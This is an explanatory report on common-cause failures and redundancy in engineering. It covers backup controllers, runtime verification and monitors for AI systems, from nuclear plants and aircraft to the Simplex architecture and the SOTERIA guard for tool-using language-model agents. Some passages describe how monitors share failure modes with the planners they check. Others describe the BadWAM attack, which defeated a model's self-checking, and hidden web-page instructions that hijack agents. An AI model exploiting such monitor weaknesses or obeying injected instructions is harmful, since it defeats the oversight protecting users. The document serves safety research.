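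If β is one-tenth, a common cause disables both sets of brakes once in 10,000 demands. Each set also fails on its own 9 times in 10,000, and those separate failures coincide less than once in a million demands. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as it would if all the failures were independent.

| Sets of brakes | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is one-tenth |
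|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

A third set adds almost no protection once a tenth of the failures are shared. Reducing that shared fraction, β, to one-hundredth would make the pair about nine times safer.

A common cause often disables only some of a group of components. American nuclear plants therefore commonly use the alpha-factor model, which has several parameters to allow for this and is described by Degonish (2026) in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*. Analysts estimate such parameters from records of past failures. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* and found that the main causes of common-mode failures were errors in design and maintenance. Downer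 gives the example of a three-engined Lockheed airliner on which the same staff had checked every engine and refitted its oil lines without the rings that prevent leaks. More than one engine then failed.

### Events that nobody separated the defences for

Engineers make defences independent by separating them, usually with particular events in mind. They put two pumps in different rooms in case of fire, or buy them from different makers in case of a manufacturing fault. But if both rooms are in the basement, one flood can disable both pumps. Engineers can't check an arrangement against an event they haven't thought of, so any protection it gives against that event is partly luck.

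In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one. According to Downer, the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. If each engine failed once in 10,000 flights, independently of the others, all four would fail together once in 10 million billion flights. But all four engines were taking in the same air, and they restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud.

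A defence is also more likely to be needed when conditions are unusual. A backup has to work when the normal system has failed, and if something unusual caused that failure, the backup faces it too. Suppose the two sets of brakes fail independently on ordinary roads, each once in 1,000 demands. Suppose also that one demand in 1,000 comes on a surface that nobody foresaw, and that half of those surfaces defeat both sets. The pair then fails about once in 2,000 demands, 500 times as often as the one in a million predicted by multiplying the two failure rates. No number of tests on ordinary roads would reveal this.

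A β estimated from long experience covers some surprises, rather like NASA's allowance for unknown risks, because the records include causes that nobody had foreseen before they first occurred. But analysts apply β only to groups of components that they have chosen. In its own risk models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission most often limits these groups to duplicate parts within one system, such as the discharge valves of parallel pumps. This is reasonable because similar parts in similar places are the most likely to fail together. But it leaves out any unsuspected link between, say, a pump and an instrument in another system, which amounts to setting β to zero for that pair.

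Foresight does not guarantee independence either. McDonnell Douglas designed the DC-10 airliner to resist flying engine fragments, and gave each of its three hydraulic systems its own pumps and reservoirs. In July 1989 a DC-10's tail engine exploded, and the fragments cut all three systems. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup guidance computer identical to the main one, which is a good defence against one computer breaking. On the rocket's first flight, in 1996, a number grew too large for the software, and both computers shut down within a fraction of a second.

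### What AI systems share with their monitors

A filter can protect an AI system by checking each action and blocking the dangerous ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey 163 works on AI systems that use learned models of their surroundings. They warn that a filter can fail together with the planner it checks if both use the same camera stream, map or internal state.

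If the shuttle's planner and filter rely on the same camera and its image freezes on a clear street, the planner will keep driving and the filter will approve. A second camera solves that problem, but a filter that reads the planner's internal state, like the monitors that rely on the driving software's world model, will still miss whatever the planner has missed. The planner and filter can also share a clock. If an old image carries a new time stamp, both will place a pedestrian where that person was a moment ago.

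Shared training data is harder to notice. Two networks built by different teams can both label a film of diesel as dry road if neither was trained on examples of spills. Developers also use learned world models to train a system in simulated situations and to test it, and Wang and colleagues point out that such a test is only as good as the evaluator's independence from the system. If the shuttle's software was trained in simulated streets that never contain diesel, it can pass every test in the same simulator and still be unprepared for the spill.

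Some newer systems use one network to predict what will happen and to choose the action. Checking for a mismatch between the two may not reveal a fault. In simulated attacks called BadWAM, researchers changed a system's actions enough to make it fail its tasks while its predictions stayed almost the same. The system had no separate monitor, so the experiment is evidence only against relying on the network to check itself.

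Wang and colleagues recommend that layers of protection have at least partly independent observations, models and authority. Independent authority matters because a monitor that can only brake by sending a request to the planner cannot brake when the planner has crashed.

Full independence is rarely possible, since a guard for a driverless car normally needs AI to perceive other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a hierarchy in which a simpler system guards each guard. The first may use AI, and engineers can verify the last by conventional methods. The shuttle's last guard might be a bumper switch that cuts the motor. The switch needs no perception, but it acts only after the shuttle has hit something.

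Engineers could estimate β for a planner and its filter by collecting hazards that the planner missed and counting how many the filter also missed. If the planner misses one hazard in 10,000, they would need about a million hazards to collect 100 misses. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the kinds of hazard they collected.

### The Fermi 1 accident

A defence can also cause an accident. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, somebody pointed out late in the design of Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium, that if the core melted, the fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the nuclear reaction. The designers therefore added a cone-shaped guide to spread out the molten fuel, and covered it with six thin sheets of zirconium, a metal that withstands great heat.

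The cone would have spread the melted fuel in the same way whatever had caused the meltdown. But it stood in the path of the sodium coolant, which pushed against its sheets whenever the pumps ran.

In June 1966 instruments showed that the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than elsewhere. In August it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter. The staff suspected faulty instruments and moved four fuel elements to see whether the high readings would follow them. On 5 October radiation alarms sounded as the operators raised the power, and the operators shut the reactor down. Two fuel elements had partly melted. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, estimates that 97 per cent of the coolant flow was blocked.

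Workers found that two of the zirconium sheets had come loose, and that the sodium had carried at least one of them up against the underside of the core. Newspapers wrongly blamed a beer can left behind by builders. Costello (1969), a project report in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, identifies the second sheet found as the more likely cause, because it had a broad flat surface.

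The accident caused no abnormal release of radioactivity, and the reactor restarted three years and nine months later, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operators did not replace the sheets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* says analysts had since decided that the event the sheets guarded against, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible. There is some reason to doubt this, since the aviation industry had also thought it impossible to lose four engines. But even if the event was possible, the sheets were a poor defence because they made a partial loss of flow more likely.

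Lochbaum argues that reviewers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a sheet broke loose. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, but reviewers can ask this kind of question without foreseeing any outside event. They need only go through the parts of the defence and work out what each could touch.

### More engines and more guards

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped to bring about the meltdown. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads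 rapidly to others.

Downer illustrates how a backup can add risk with an imaginary, very unreliable aircraft. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Otherwise the aircraft can fly on a single engine. He compares two engines with four, and the same calculation works for any number:

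| Engines | All stop without an explosion | At least one explodes | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Two | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Four | Under 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The second engine is well worth having, but the third and fourth make the aircraft more dangerous. Boeing used a similar argument, with very different probabilities, to claim that its 777 was safer with two engines.

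A person or a computer also has to decide which engine or computer has failed, and that decision can be wrong. In January 1989 the crew of a British Midland 737 shut down the wrong engine, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Engineers can duplicate the decision-maker, but then something has to choose between the duplicates. In the Cruise crash, the decision-maker was software, which mistook the collision for a side impact and started to pull over.

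A backup can also break unnoticed while it is idle. In 1995 American regulators criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its reserve part could fail undetected, after which a single further fault could cause a disaster. Suppose a backup breaks on average once in ten years. If it is tested and repaired every year, it is out of order about 5 per cent of the time. If it is never tested, there is a 63 per cent chance that it no longer works after ten years.

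Safety measures that rely on people have further problems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons for caution in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). An added guard may be working for the attackers. If one recruit in 1,000 would help them, a force of 10 has a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a force of 100 has a chance of nearly 10 per cent. Guards may also do less because they expect others to do the job, and managers may take greater risks because they feel protected.

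Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives examples of the last two. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Operators of a machine with a second limit detector may run it past the first. Norman adds a fourth problem, that conscientious workers will defeat a safeguard that gets in their way, for example by propping open a locked door.

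Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a simulation where managers keep hiring guards until a facility seems secure. When the guards could include infiltrators and the managers' ability to supervise did not grow, security rose at first and then fell before it reached the target. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not reverse the gains, but it left the facility more vulnerable to infiltrators. A simulation built from Sagan's assumptions can show that they are enough to produce the effect, but not how strong it is at a real plant.

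Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the best number of guards depends on how much each added guard weakens the others. In one of Sagan's calculations, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each addition takes 15 percentage points off every guard. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, a force of two is best, at 84 per cent, and a force of six is useless. Bunn kept the 15 per cent but, for each addition, took it off each guard's remaining effectiveness. The force then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If the loss is 5 per cent, five guards are 99 per cent effective.

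Bunn also named ways that a larger guard force can improve security. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and a larger force can ensure that nobody does a critical job alone. He suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage. His criticism is fair, since Sagan's argument gives managers good reason to look for harm from added guards but no estimate of how large that harm is.

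### Diversity, distance and simplicity

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's case against duplicate equipment but think him too pessimistic, because duplication is the only safety measure he considers. Designers can also remove a hazard, or simplify a system and loosen the links between its parts. They cite air traffic control as evidence that this works. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited, carefully managed handovers, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision.

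Lifeboats are another of their examples, since nobody has to predict why a ship might sink to provide them. But lifeboats can also do harm. In 1915 the excursion ship *Eastland*, which already had a history of instability, rolled over at a dock in Chicago, and more than 800 people died. Its owners had recently added lifeboats and rafts to its upper decks in response to the sinking of the *Titanic*. Lochbaum compares the accident at Fermi 1 with this one.

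Engineers who want a backup can make it different from the original. An aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, in the hope that whatever causes an error in one reading will not affect the others. Downer reports that in experiments such diversity made systems safer than identical copies did, but less safe than full independence would have. One reason is that designers tend to share assumptions about what conditions are normal. Two engines of different designs, each built to swallow birds of up to 4 pounds, will both have trouble with a 20-pound swan.

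Two pumps 100 metres apart will not both be lost to an explosion, a falling crane or a burst pipe that does damage only within 50 metres, whether or not the designers considered these events. Distance is in effect a safety margin measured in metres, and like other margins it covers only one variable. It does not protect against an ash cloud many kilometres wide or a fault in software that both pumps use.

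Aviation offers some evidence that the combination works. Van Rensselar (2013), in *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, counts multiple hydraulic systems as a major reason today's aircraft are safer, though flaws remain. In November 2010 an engine disc burst on a Qantas Airbus A380, and a fragment cut a hydraulic line in the wing, much as fragments had on the DC-10. This time the aircraft stayed under control and landed safely. The A380's hydraulic circuits run along separate routes, and electrically powered units can also move some of its control surfaces.

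*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) attributes the absence of accidental nuclear explosions to three principles and to simple mechanical parts. Isolation means that a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility means that the barrier opens only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Inoperability means that some part essential to detonation stops working in a fire or crash before the barrier does. A fire hot enough to destroy the barrier therefore disables the bomb first.

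Leveson mentions the bombs lost in aircraft accidents at Palomares in 1966 and Thule in 1968, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. American engineers developed the three principles in this form only afterwards, so those accidents are evidence for the simpler precautions of the time. The record since then is good, but few accidents have been severe enough to test the principles.

Leveson would give AI no part in controlling nuclear weapons, because nobody can yet provide strong enough assurance that it will behave safely. She accepts that making a system simple enough may mean giving up some of what it was meant to do. The lock on a bomb avoids most of this loss because it only has to stay shut until it receives one particular signal. A guard for a driverless car has to let the car move through traffic all day and intervene only when the next movement would be unsafe.

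## Backup controllers that carry their own proof

A guard for a driverless car has to recognise an unsafe movement in time and have something safe to do instead. Control engineers have a well-known design for this, the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

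### A simple program behind a complex one

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with programs that sort a list. The output must be in the right order, while speed is desirable but not essential. Suppose engineers have proved a slow, simple program correct but cannot do the same for a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if they wrap it in a small verified program. This program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks the order in a single pass through the list. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead.

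The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a person could even take the fast program's place. Nobody has to list the bugs the program might contain, so the arrangement is cause-independent with respect to its faults.

Machines are harder to guard, because there is often no quick test of whether a command is correct. Simplex relies on a weaker test, which is whether the machine would still be in a state from which a simple controller could recover it. If so, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. The design has three parts:

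- The high-performance controller normally runs the machine. It can be a neural network or anything else that engineers cannot verify.
- The high-assurance controller is simple and verified, but less capable.
- The decision logic, also verified, switches to the high-assurance controller before the machine leaves the states from which that controller can recover it.

A car travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle. Its simple controller only brakes. The proof assumes that the brakes begin to act within half a second and then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. The car therefore covers at most 7.5 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, so the controller can stop it in time from any distance of 26.25 metres or more. The combinations of speed and distance from which the controller can stop the car in time form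 what engineers call the safety envelope.

Suppose the obstacle is 40 metres away, the complex controller has not detected it, and the decision logic runs ten times a second. At full speed the car travels 1.5 metres per step, so after nine steps it is 26.5 metres away and still inside the envelope. A tenth step would bring it to 25 metres, which the simple controller's proof does not cover. The decision logic therefore switches to the simple controller after the ninth step, and the car stops 25 centimetres short of the obstacle.

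The envelope also has to be invariant, meaning that once the simple controller takes over inside it, the machine never leaves it. Two situations can look much the same but differ in whether the machine can recover. Ma and colleagues describe two similar traffic scenes, in one of which a guardrail and a neighbouring vehicle leave no room to swerve.

Sha uses the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight software is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can keep stable. Sha counts the old control laws as simple because engineers understand them well, so confidence in this backup comes largely from experience.

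### When the machine itself changes

Simplex handles faulty software better than a damaged machine. Engineers calculate the envelope from a model of how the machine moves, and damage can make that model wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) gives the example of a wheeled cart that balances a pole. If a wheel is damaged, friction increases, and the old envelope may include states from which the simple controller can no longer keep the pole upright.

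Their version adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's movements depart from the model. The backup takes over when this estimate exceeds a limit or when the machine is about to leave the envelope. It uses robust control, which tolerates deviations from the model up to a stated size. Wang and colleagues proved that the backup keeps the machine within a small, known distance of an idealised version whose behaviour engineers can calculate in full.

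The proof covers a bent axle or a lost panel even though neither is listed in it. But it assumes that engineers know beforehand how large the deviations can get, that failures do not follow one another too quickly, and that the sensors and actuators keep working. Instead of listing kinds of damage, engineers have to choose a few numbers before the damage happens.

### Checking the backup plan during operation

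Engineers have a standard way to construct a verified simple controller for a machine whose equations are linear, but no such direct method for most other machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which neither controller needs a proof. The decision module stores a plan, a sequence of commands that ends in a condition the machine can safely remain in indefinitely. A car might steer to the roadside and stop, a drone might land, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that do not cross.

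At each step:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that starts with that command and then leads to safety.
3. The decision module calculates where the plan would take the machine under every disturbance its model allows.
4. If the whole plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the calculation takes too long, the old plan stays.
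5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

In the car, the stored plan is to brake to a stop. The main controller proposes driving at 15 metres per second for another tenth of a second and then braking. If that is safe, the car drives on; otherwise it starts the braking that it checked a moment earlier.

The proof of safety is short. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. After the machine carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, whatever either controller does. A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to safety and the other two parts work as well as possible.

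In one case study, neural networks steered 15 F-16 fighter aircraft across a circle at the same time. Two of the aircraft collided without the checks, but with them all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

The calculation in step 3 needs an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this too great a burden, since traditional control theory needs one as well. That is a fair defence of the method against its rivals, but the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. On a road icier than the model allows, the module will keep approving braking plans that cannot stop the car in time.

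### Every lawful move by other road users

For a self-driving car, the hardest thing to model is what other people will do. Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that every traffic situation is different, and that engineers would have too many to verify in advance even after grouping similar ones. They propose that the car verify each planned movement while it drives.

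The car does this by calculating every place another road user could reach. Suppose a vehicle 30 metres ahead is moving at 10 metres per second. It can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 4, and the speed limit is 14 metres per second. After one second it will be between 36 and 42 metres from where the first car is now, and after two seconds between about 36 and 56 metres. The first car's plan is safe if it stays out of that stretch at each moment, however the driver ahead brakes or accelerates within those limits, so the designers don't have to list the reasons a driver might brake.

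Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aim for "legal safety", which means that the automated car never causes an accident, even though others may do anything that traffic rules permit. Their method checks the movement that the car's ordinary planner intends and supplies a fallback in critical situations. In tests on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe movements, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. This is good evidence for the central idea of Simplex, since a planner that ignores all traffic is about as bad as a main controller can be.

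According to Pek, earlier methods were too slow for planners that update 20 or more times a second, and many offered no alternative when a plan turned out to be unsafe. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a rough calculation and refine it while time remains. The rough version overestimates where other road users could be, so if time runs out, the car drives more hesitantly but no less safely.

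The calculation covers only what other road users could do within the traffic rules. It doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light, or a pedestrian whom another car throws into the road, as in the Cruise crash. Researchers could drop the assumption that drivers obey the law, but if any oncoming car might swerve across the centre line at any moment, the places it could reach would soon fill both lanes and hardly any plan would pass. The calculation also makes a separate assumption about the car's own grip on the road. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested an earlier version on a real automated vehicle. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, they state that safety is guaranteed only "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors".

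### The price of a weaker assumption

Suppose the car's domain does not mention ice, and the car meets ice that reduces its braking from 6 to 2 metres per second every second. From 15 metres per second, it now needs 63.75 metres to stop, 7.5 during the delay and 56.25 while braking. If the backup starts 26.25 metres from an obstacle, as its proof permits, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second (44 kilometres per hour).

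Engineers can avoid this by assuming in the backup's proof that the car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared. With the same 26.25-metre gap, the car can then drive at no more than about 9.3 metres per second. In general, for a gap *d*, a delay *t* and an assumed deceleration *a*, the highest permitted speed is √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

| Braking that the proof assumes | Highest speed with a 26.25-metre gap | Time to drive one kilometre |
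|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15.0 m/s | 67 seconds |
| 4 m/s² | 12.6 m/s | 79 seconds |
| 2 m/s² | 9.3 m/s | 108 seconds |
| 1 m/s² | 6.8 m/s | 148 seconds |

Each row covers every surface that provides at least that much braking, including surfaces nobody has thought of. A proof that assumed no braking would cover every road, but it would apply only to a parked car.

The backup's assumption limits the car's speed on dry roads too, even if the backup never takes over, because the decision logic must keep the car recoverable at every moment. Engineers can raise this limit, for example by fitting longer-range sensors. With a clear view of 63.75 metres, the car could drive at 15 metres per second under the weaker assumption.

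The car could have two backup proofs, one for good grip and one for poor, and switch to the second when a monitor detects that the brakes are working badly. This helps, but like the shuttle's rule for weak braking, it can take effect too late. Slowing on the ice from 15 to 9.3 metres per second takes about 42 metres, including the half-second delay. Until the car has slowed to that speed, neither proof protects it from an obstacle that appears 26.25 metres ahead.

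Another option is to require less of the backup. Suppose engineers accept that the car may hit something on an unexpectedly slippery road, but never at more than 5 metres per second. With braking of 2 metres per second squared and the same gap, it could then drive at 10.4 metres per second, compared with 9.3 if it must never hit anything. This reduced requirement is a core specification, a smaller set of safety requirements that the backup must still meet outside the operating domain. The gain in speed is small here because the car must still lose most of its speed before any collision.

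### Backups in guaranteed safe AI

In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an automated car, the car must satisfy the full rulebook within a stated set of scenarios. Outside those scenarios, a backup system, possibly with several levels, must still maintain a smaller core specification. Each backup has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. If monitors find that the main model's assumptions no longer hold, the car switches to a backup before anything goes wrong.

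They want a trustworthy backup for other safety-critical systems as well, because switching off the main AI can be dangerous, as in a moving car. They also suggest granting permission to operate only for a limited time, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

They calculate that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 96.5 per cent for an hour and 99.94 per cent for a minute. But sixty consecutive one-minute permissions together give the same 96.5 per cent, unless the check at each renewal can detect that the model has gone wrong.

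The driving example is a sketch that does not settle what the backup should assume, but the braking figures show why that choice is hard to postpone. To keep any impact on ice below 5 metres per second, the car must be driving at 10.4 metres per second or less when it meets the ice. A core specification for conditions outside the domain therefore restricts what the system may do inside the domain, and engineers have to decide how much performance to give up for conditions they cannot name.

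### The backup policy at ARIA

The Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned to develop such backups. Dalrymple, who directed the programme before Ammann, listed them among the machine-learning objectives in its first thesis. Researchers were to train AI policies that perform well in typical situations and come with proofs that they are safe for a limited period. If the high-performance policy failed verification, the system would switch to a "backup" policy that performed somewhat less well but had stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. A fast verifier could also check each decision as the system runs, so that researchers would not have to prove every possible case beforehand.

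In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition for this machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the work to its tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

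That reasoning is convincing for writing proofs and training policies, both of which stronger general models should make easier. It applies less well to deciding how weak a backup's assumptions should be, since that is a decision about how much performance people will give up.

Part of the original idea remains in the May 2026 thesis. Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together, so that the proof covers their combined behaviour, including switching between controllers. But this is now one possible application among many. The programme has started with cybersecurity, with a move to physical systems planned as its tools mature, and is due to end in late 2027.

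### Holding still, retreating or correcting

The proofs so far show that a fallback is safe if its model is right, but they don't show which kind of fallback works best when a system has no proof, as is usual for robots that run on learned models. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of fallback in simulation.

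Their robot arm carries objects past a charged battery. A metal object can short-circuit the battery if it comes close to both terminals at once. A filter predicts the object's position three steps ahead, and if the learned controller's next movement would bring the object too close, the filter substitutes another:

- Holding cancels the movement.
- Retreating moves the object away from the terminals.
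- Sampled search tries a fixed set of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original command.
- Barrier projection calculates a small correction that keeps the movement acceptable.

| Fallback | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Retreating | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% |

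These figures are for a filter that rejects movements near both terminals at once, and a hazard means coming within 20 millimetres of both. Retreating removed nearly all the hazards and reduced the number of completed tasks very little. Holding cut completed tasks by two-thirds and was no safer. The filter intervened on about 21 per cent of steps with holding and 2 per cent with retreating. A likely reason is that a robot that stops stays where it was, and its controller keeps commanding the same forbidden movement.

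The two methods that stayed closest to the original command left many more hazards. Cao and colleagues suggest that small corrections keep the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where it is repeatedly at risk. Under a different filter rule, which kept the object away from each terminal separately, sampled search led to hazards in 35.9 per cent of runs, more than with no filter. Designers usually want a guard to interfere as little as possible. With an exact model, a state just inside the safety envelope is as safe as any other, but with a three-step forecast and no proof, it helps to keep some distance from the edge.

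The filter was more sensitive to errors in the object's size than to errors in the terminals' positions. When its estimates of the positions were typically off by 20 millimetres, the hazard rate under that second rule rose from 1.6 to 9.4 per cent. A typical error of 10 millimetres in the object's size raised it to 12 per cent. The position errors were independent, so one could partly offset the other, but an underestimated object seems further from both terminals than it is. The margin also needed retuning for a different object, so an item nobody had measured could make the filter less effective.

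The experiment involved only one kind of hazard, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee. Retreating works well for the arm in the experiment because the space it came from is usually empty. A car in traffic can seldom back away. Even holding still can be difficult for some machines. Ma and colleagues note that a humanoid robot carrying a load may have to adjust its footing before it can wait.

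### Runtime checks for language-model agents

Some AI systems act by calling software tools, for example to cancel a flight or issue a refund. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a guard for such agents that likewise separates an unverified planner from a verified check.

The method starts with a company's written policy, such as an airline's cancellation rules. A language model translates the policy into logical formulas, which people check and complete. One formula requires the agent, before cancelling a booking, to confirm that none of its flights has departed. For each task, the agent writes a plan with branches for different results, and a program tries to prove that the plan follows every formula and cannot get stuck. While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a formula. The agent can then fall back on the plan to continue.

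He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four language models. No run broke any of the formulas, while each of the four alternatives allowed some violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 per cent for the best alternative.

This result depended on the monitor. In a test with a smaller model, 20 per cent of the airline tasks involved a violation when the agent had verified plans but no monitor, because plans can remain partly unverified and agents can depart from them. The monitor blocks a forbidden call whatever the cause, whether the model misread the policy, invented a booking number or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

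This protection also lowers the overall completion rate. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of a set of long office-style tasks, but only 11.6 per cent without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 per cent, all within the rules.

The perfect record applies to 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for the office tasks. He and colleagues had checked clause by clause that the formulas covered the policies. But while auditing the results, they found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out, and they corrected the list. If this happens with a few pages of written policy, it will happen more often where nobody has written the rules down. The formulas also apply only to tool calls, so an agent could give a customer false information in conversation without breaking any of them.

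One check covers failures outside the listed rules. The proofs assume that each tool behaves as described, so the monitor compares every result with the tool's description. If a result doesn't match, the proofs no longer apply and the monitor stops the whole task. The monitor can therefore detect a broken assumption without identifying the cause, but stopping may cause harm if the agent has already cancelled the old flight and not yet booked the new one.

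## Whether a defence can make up for an incomplete operating domain

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have proved that it has at most a one in a million chance of injuring somebody on a trip inside its operating domain. The domain does not list spills, so the proof does not cover a trip over spilled diesel. The engineers expect the domain to have other gaps but cannot name them, so they add a fallback that stops the shuttle when something seems wrong. A regulator then asks whether the fallback makes up for the gaps.

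That could mean three things:

- The fallback lowers the expected harm, so fewer people get hurt in a million trips.
- It restores the original guarantee, so the chance of an injury is at most one in a million on every trip, whatever is on the road.
- It provides a weaker guarantee on a wider domain, such as never hitting anybody at more than 5 metres per second on any surface with at least a third of normal grip.

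A fallback can often reduce expected harm, but it can rarely restore the original guarantee. It can provide a weaker guarantee only where engineers can state new assumptions and find evidence for them.

### Why the original guarantee rarely comes back

A proof of safety no longer guarantees anything once one of its assumptions fails. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) examine control programs generated automatically from a statement of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the system meets its guarantees". Their example is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a program that does only what the statement requires might stop serving every plane. They would prefer one that responds a little more slowly or ignores only the extra plane.

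That program would be better, but it still would not meet the original guarantee. Bloem and colleagues note that designers usually add an assumption only because they need it. If a fallback could keep the chance of injury below one in a million on any surface, the engineers could have proved that figure without assuming anything about grip.

A defence can partly restore the guarantee, because engineers make some assumptions to improve performance. The shuttle's engineers assume good grip so that it can drive at 25 mph. A fallback that slows it to jogging pace therefore restores the guarantee on many slippery roads, but only after the shuttle has slowed down.

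A system can also tolerate brief violations. Some researchers build programs that keep their guarantees as long as no more than a set number of violations occur before the system has had time to recover. Engineers might prove, for example, that the shuttle stays safe if its camera misses two frames in a row and then works normally for a second. This widens the domain by a known amount, but a third missed frame before the system recovers is still outside it.

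### A weaker guarantee on a wider domain

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) works out a weaker guarantee in detail for drones and aircraft that use a neural network to interpret camera images. In one simulation, aircraft taxied along a runway using a network trained only on clear mornings. Rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates of the aircraft's position became badly wrong, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

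Their design has a fallback that does not use the camera, and a detector that starts it when the network's estimates seem unreliable. They tune the detector on recorded runs in which the network failed. If the runs in service resemble the recorded ones, the detector will miss only a small, known share of failures. They proved that

chance of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(*N* + 1) − *D*

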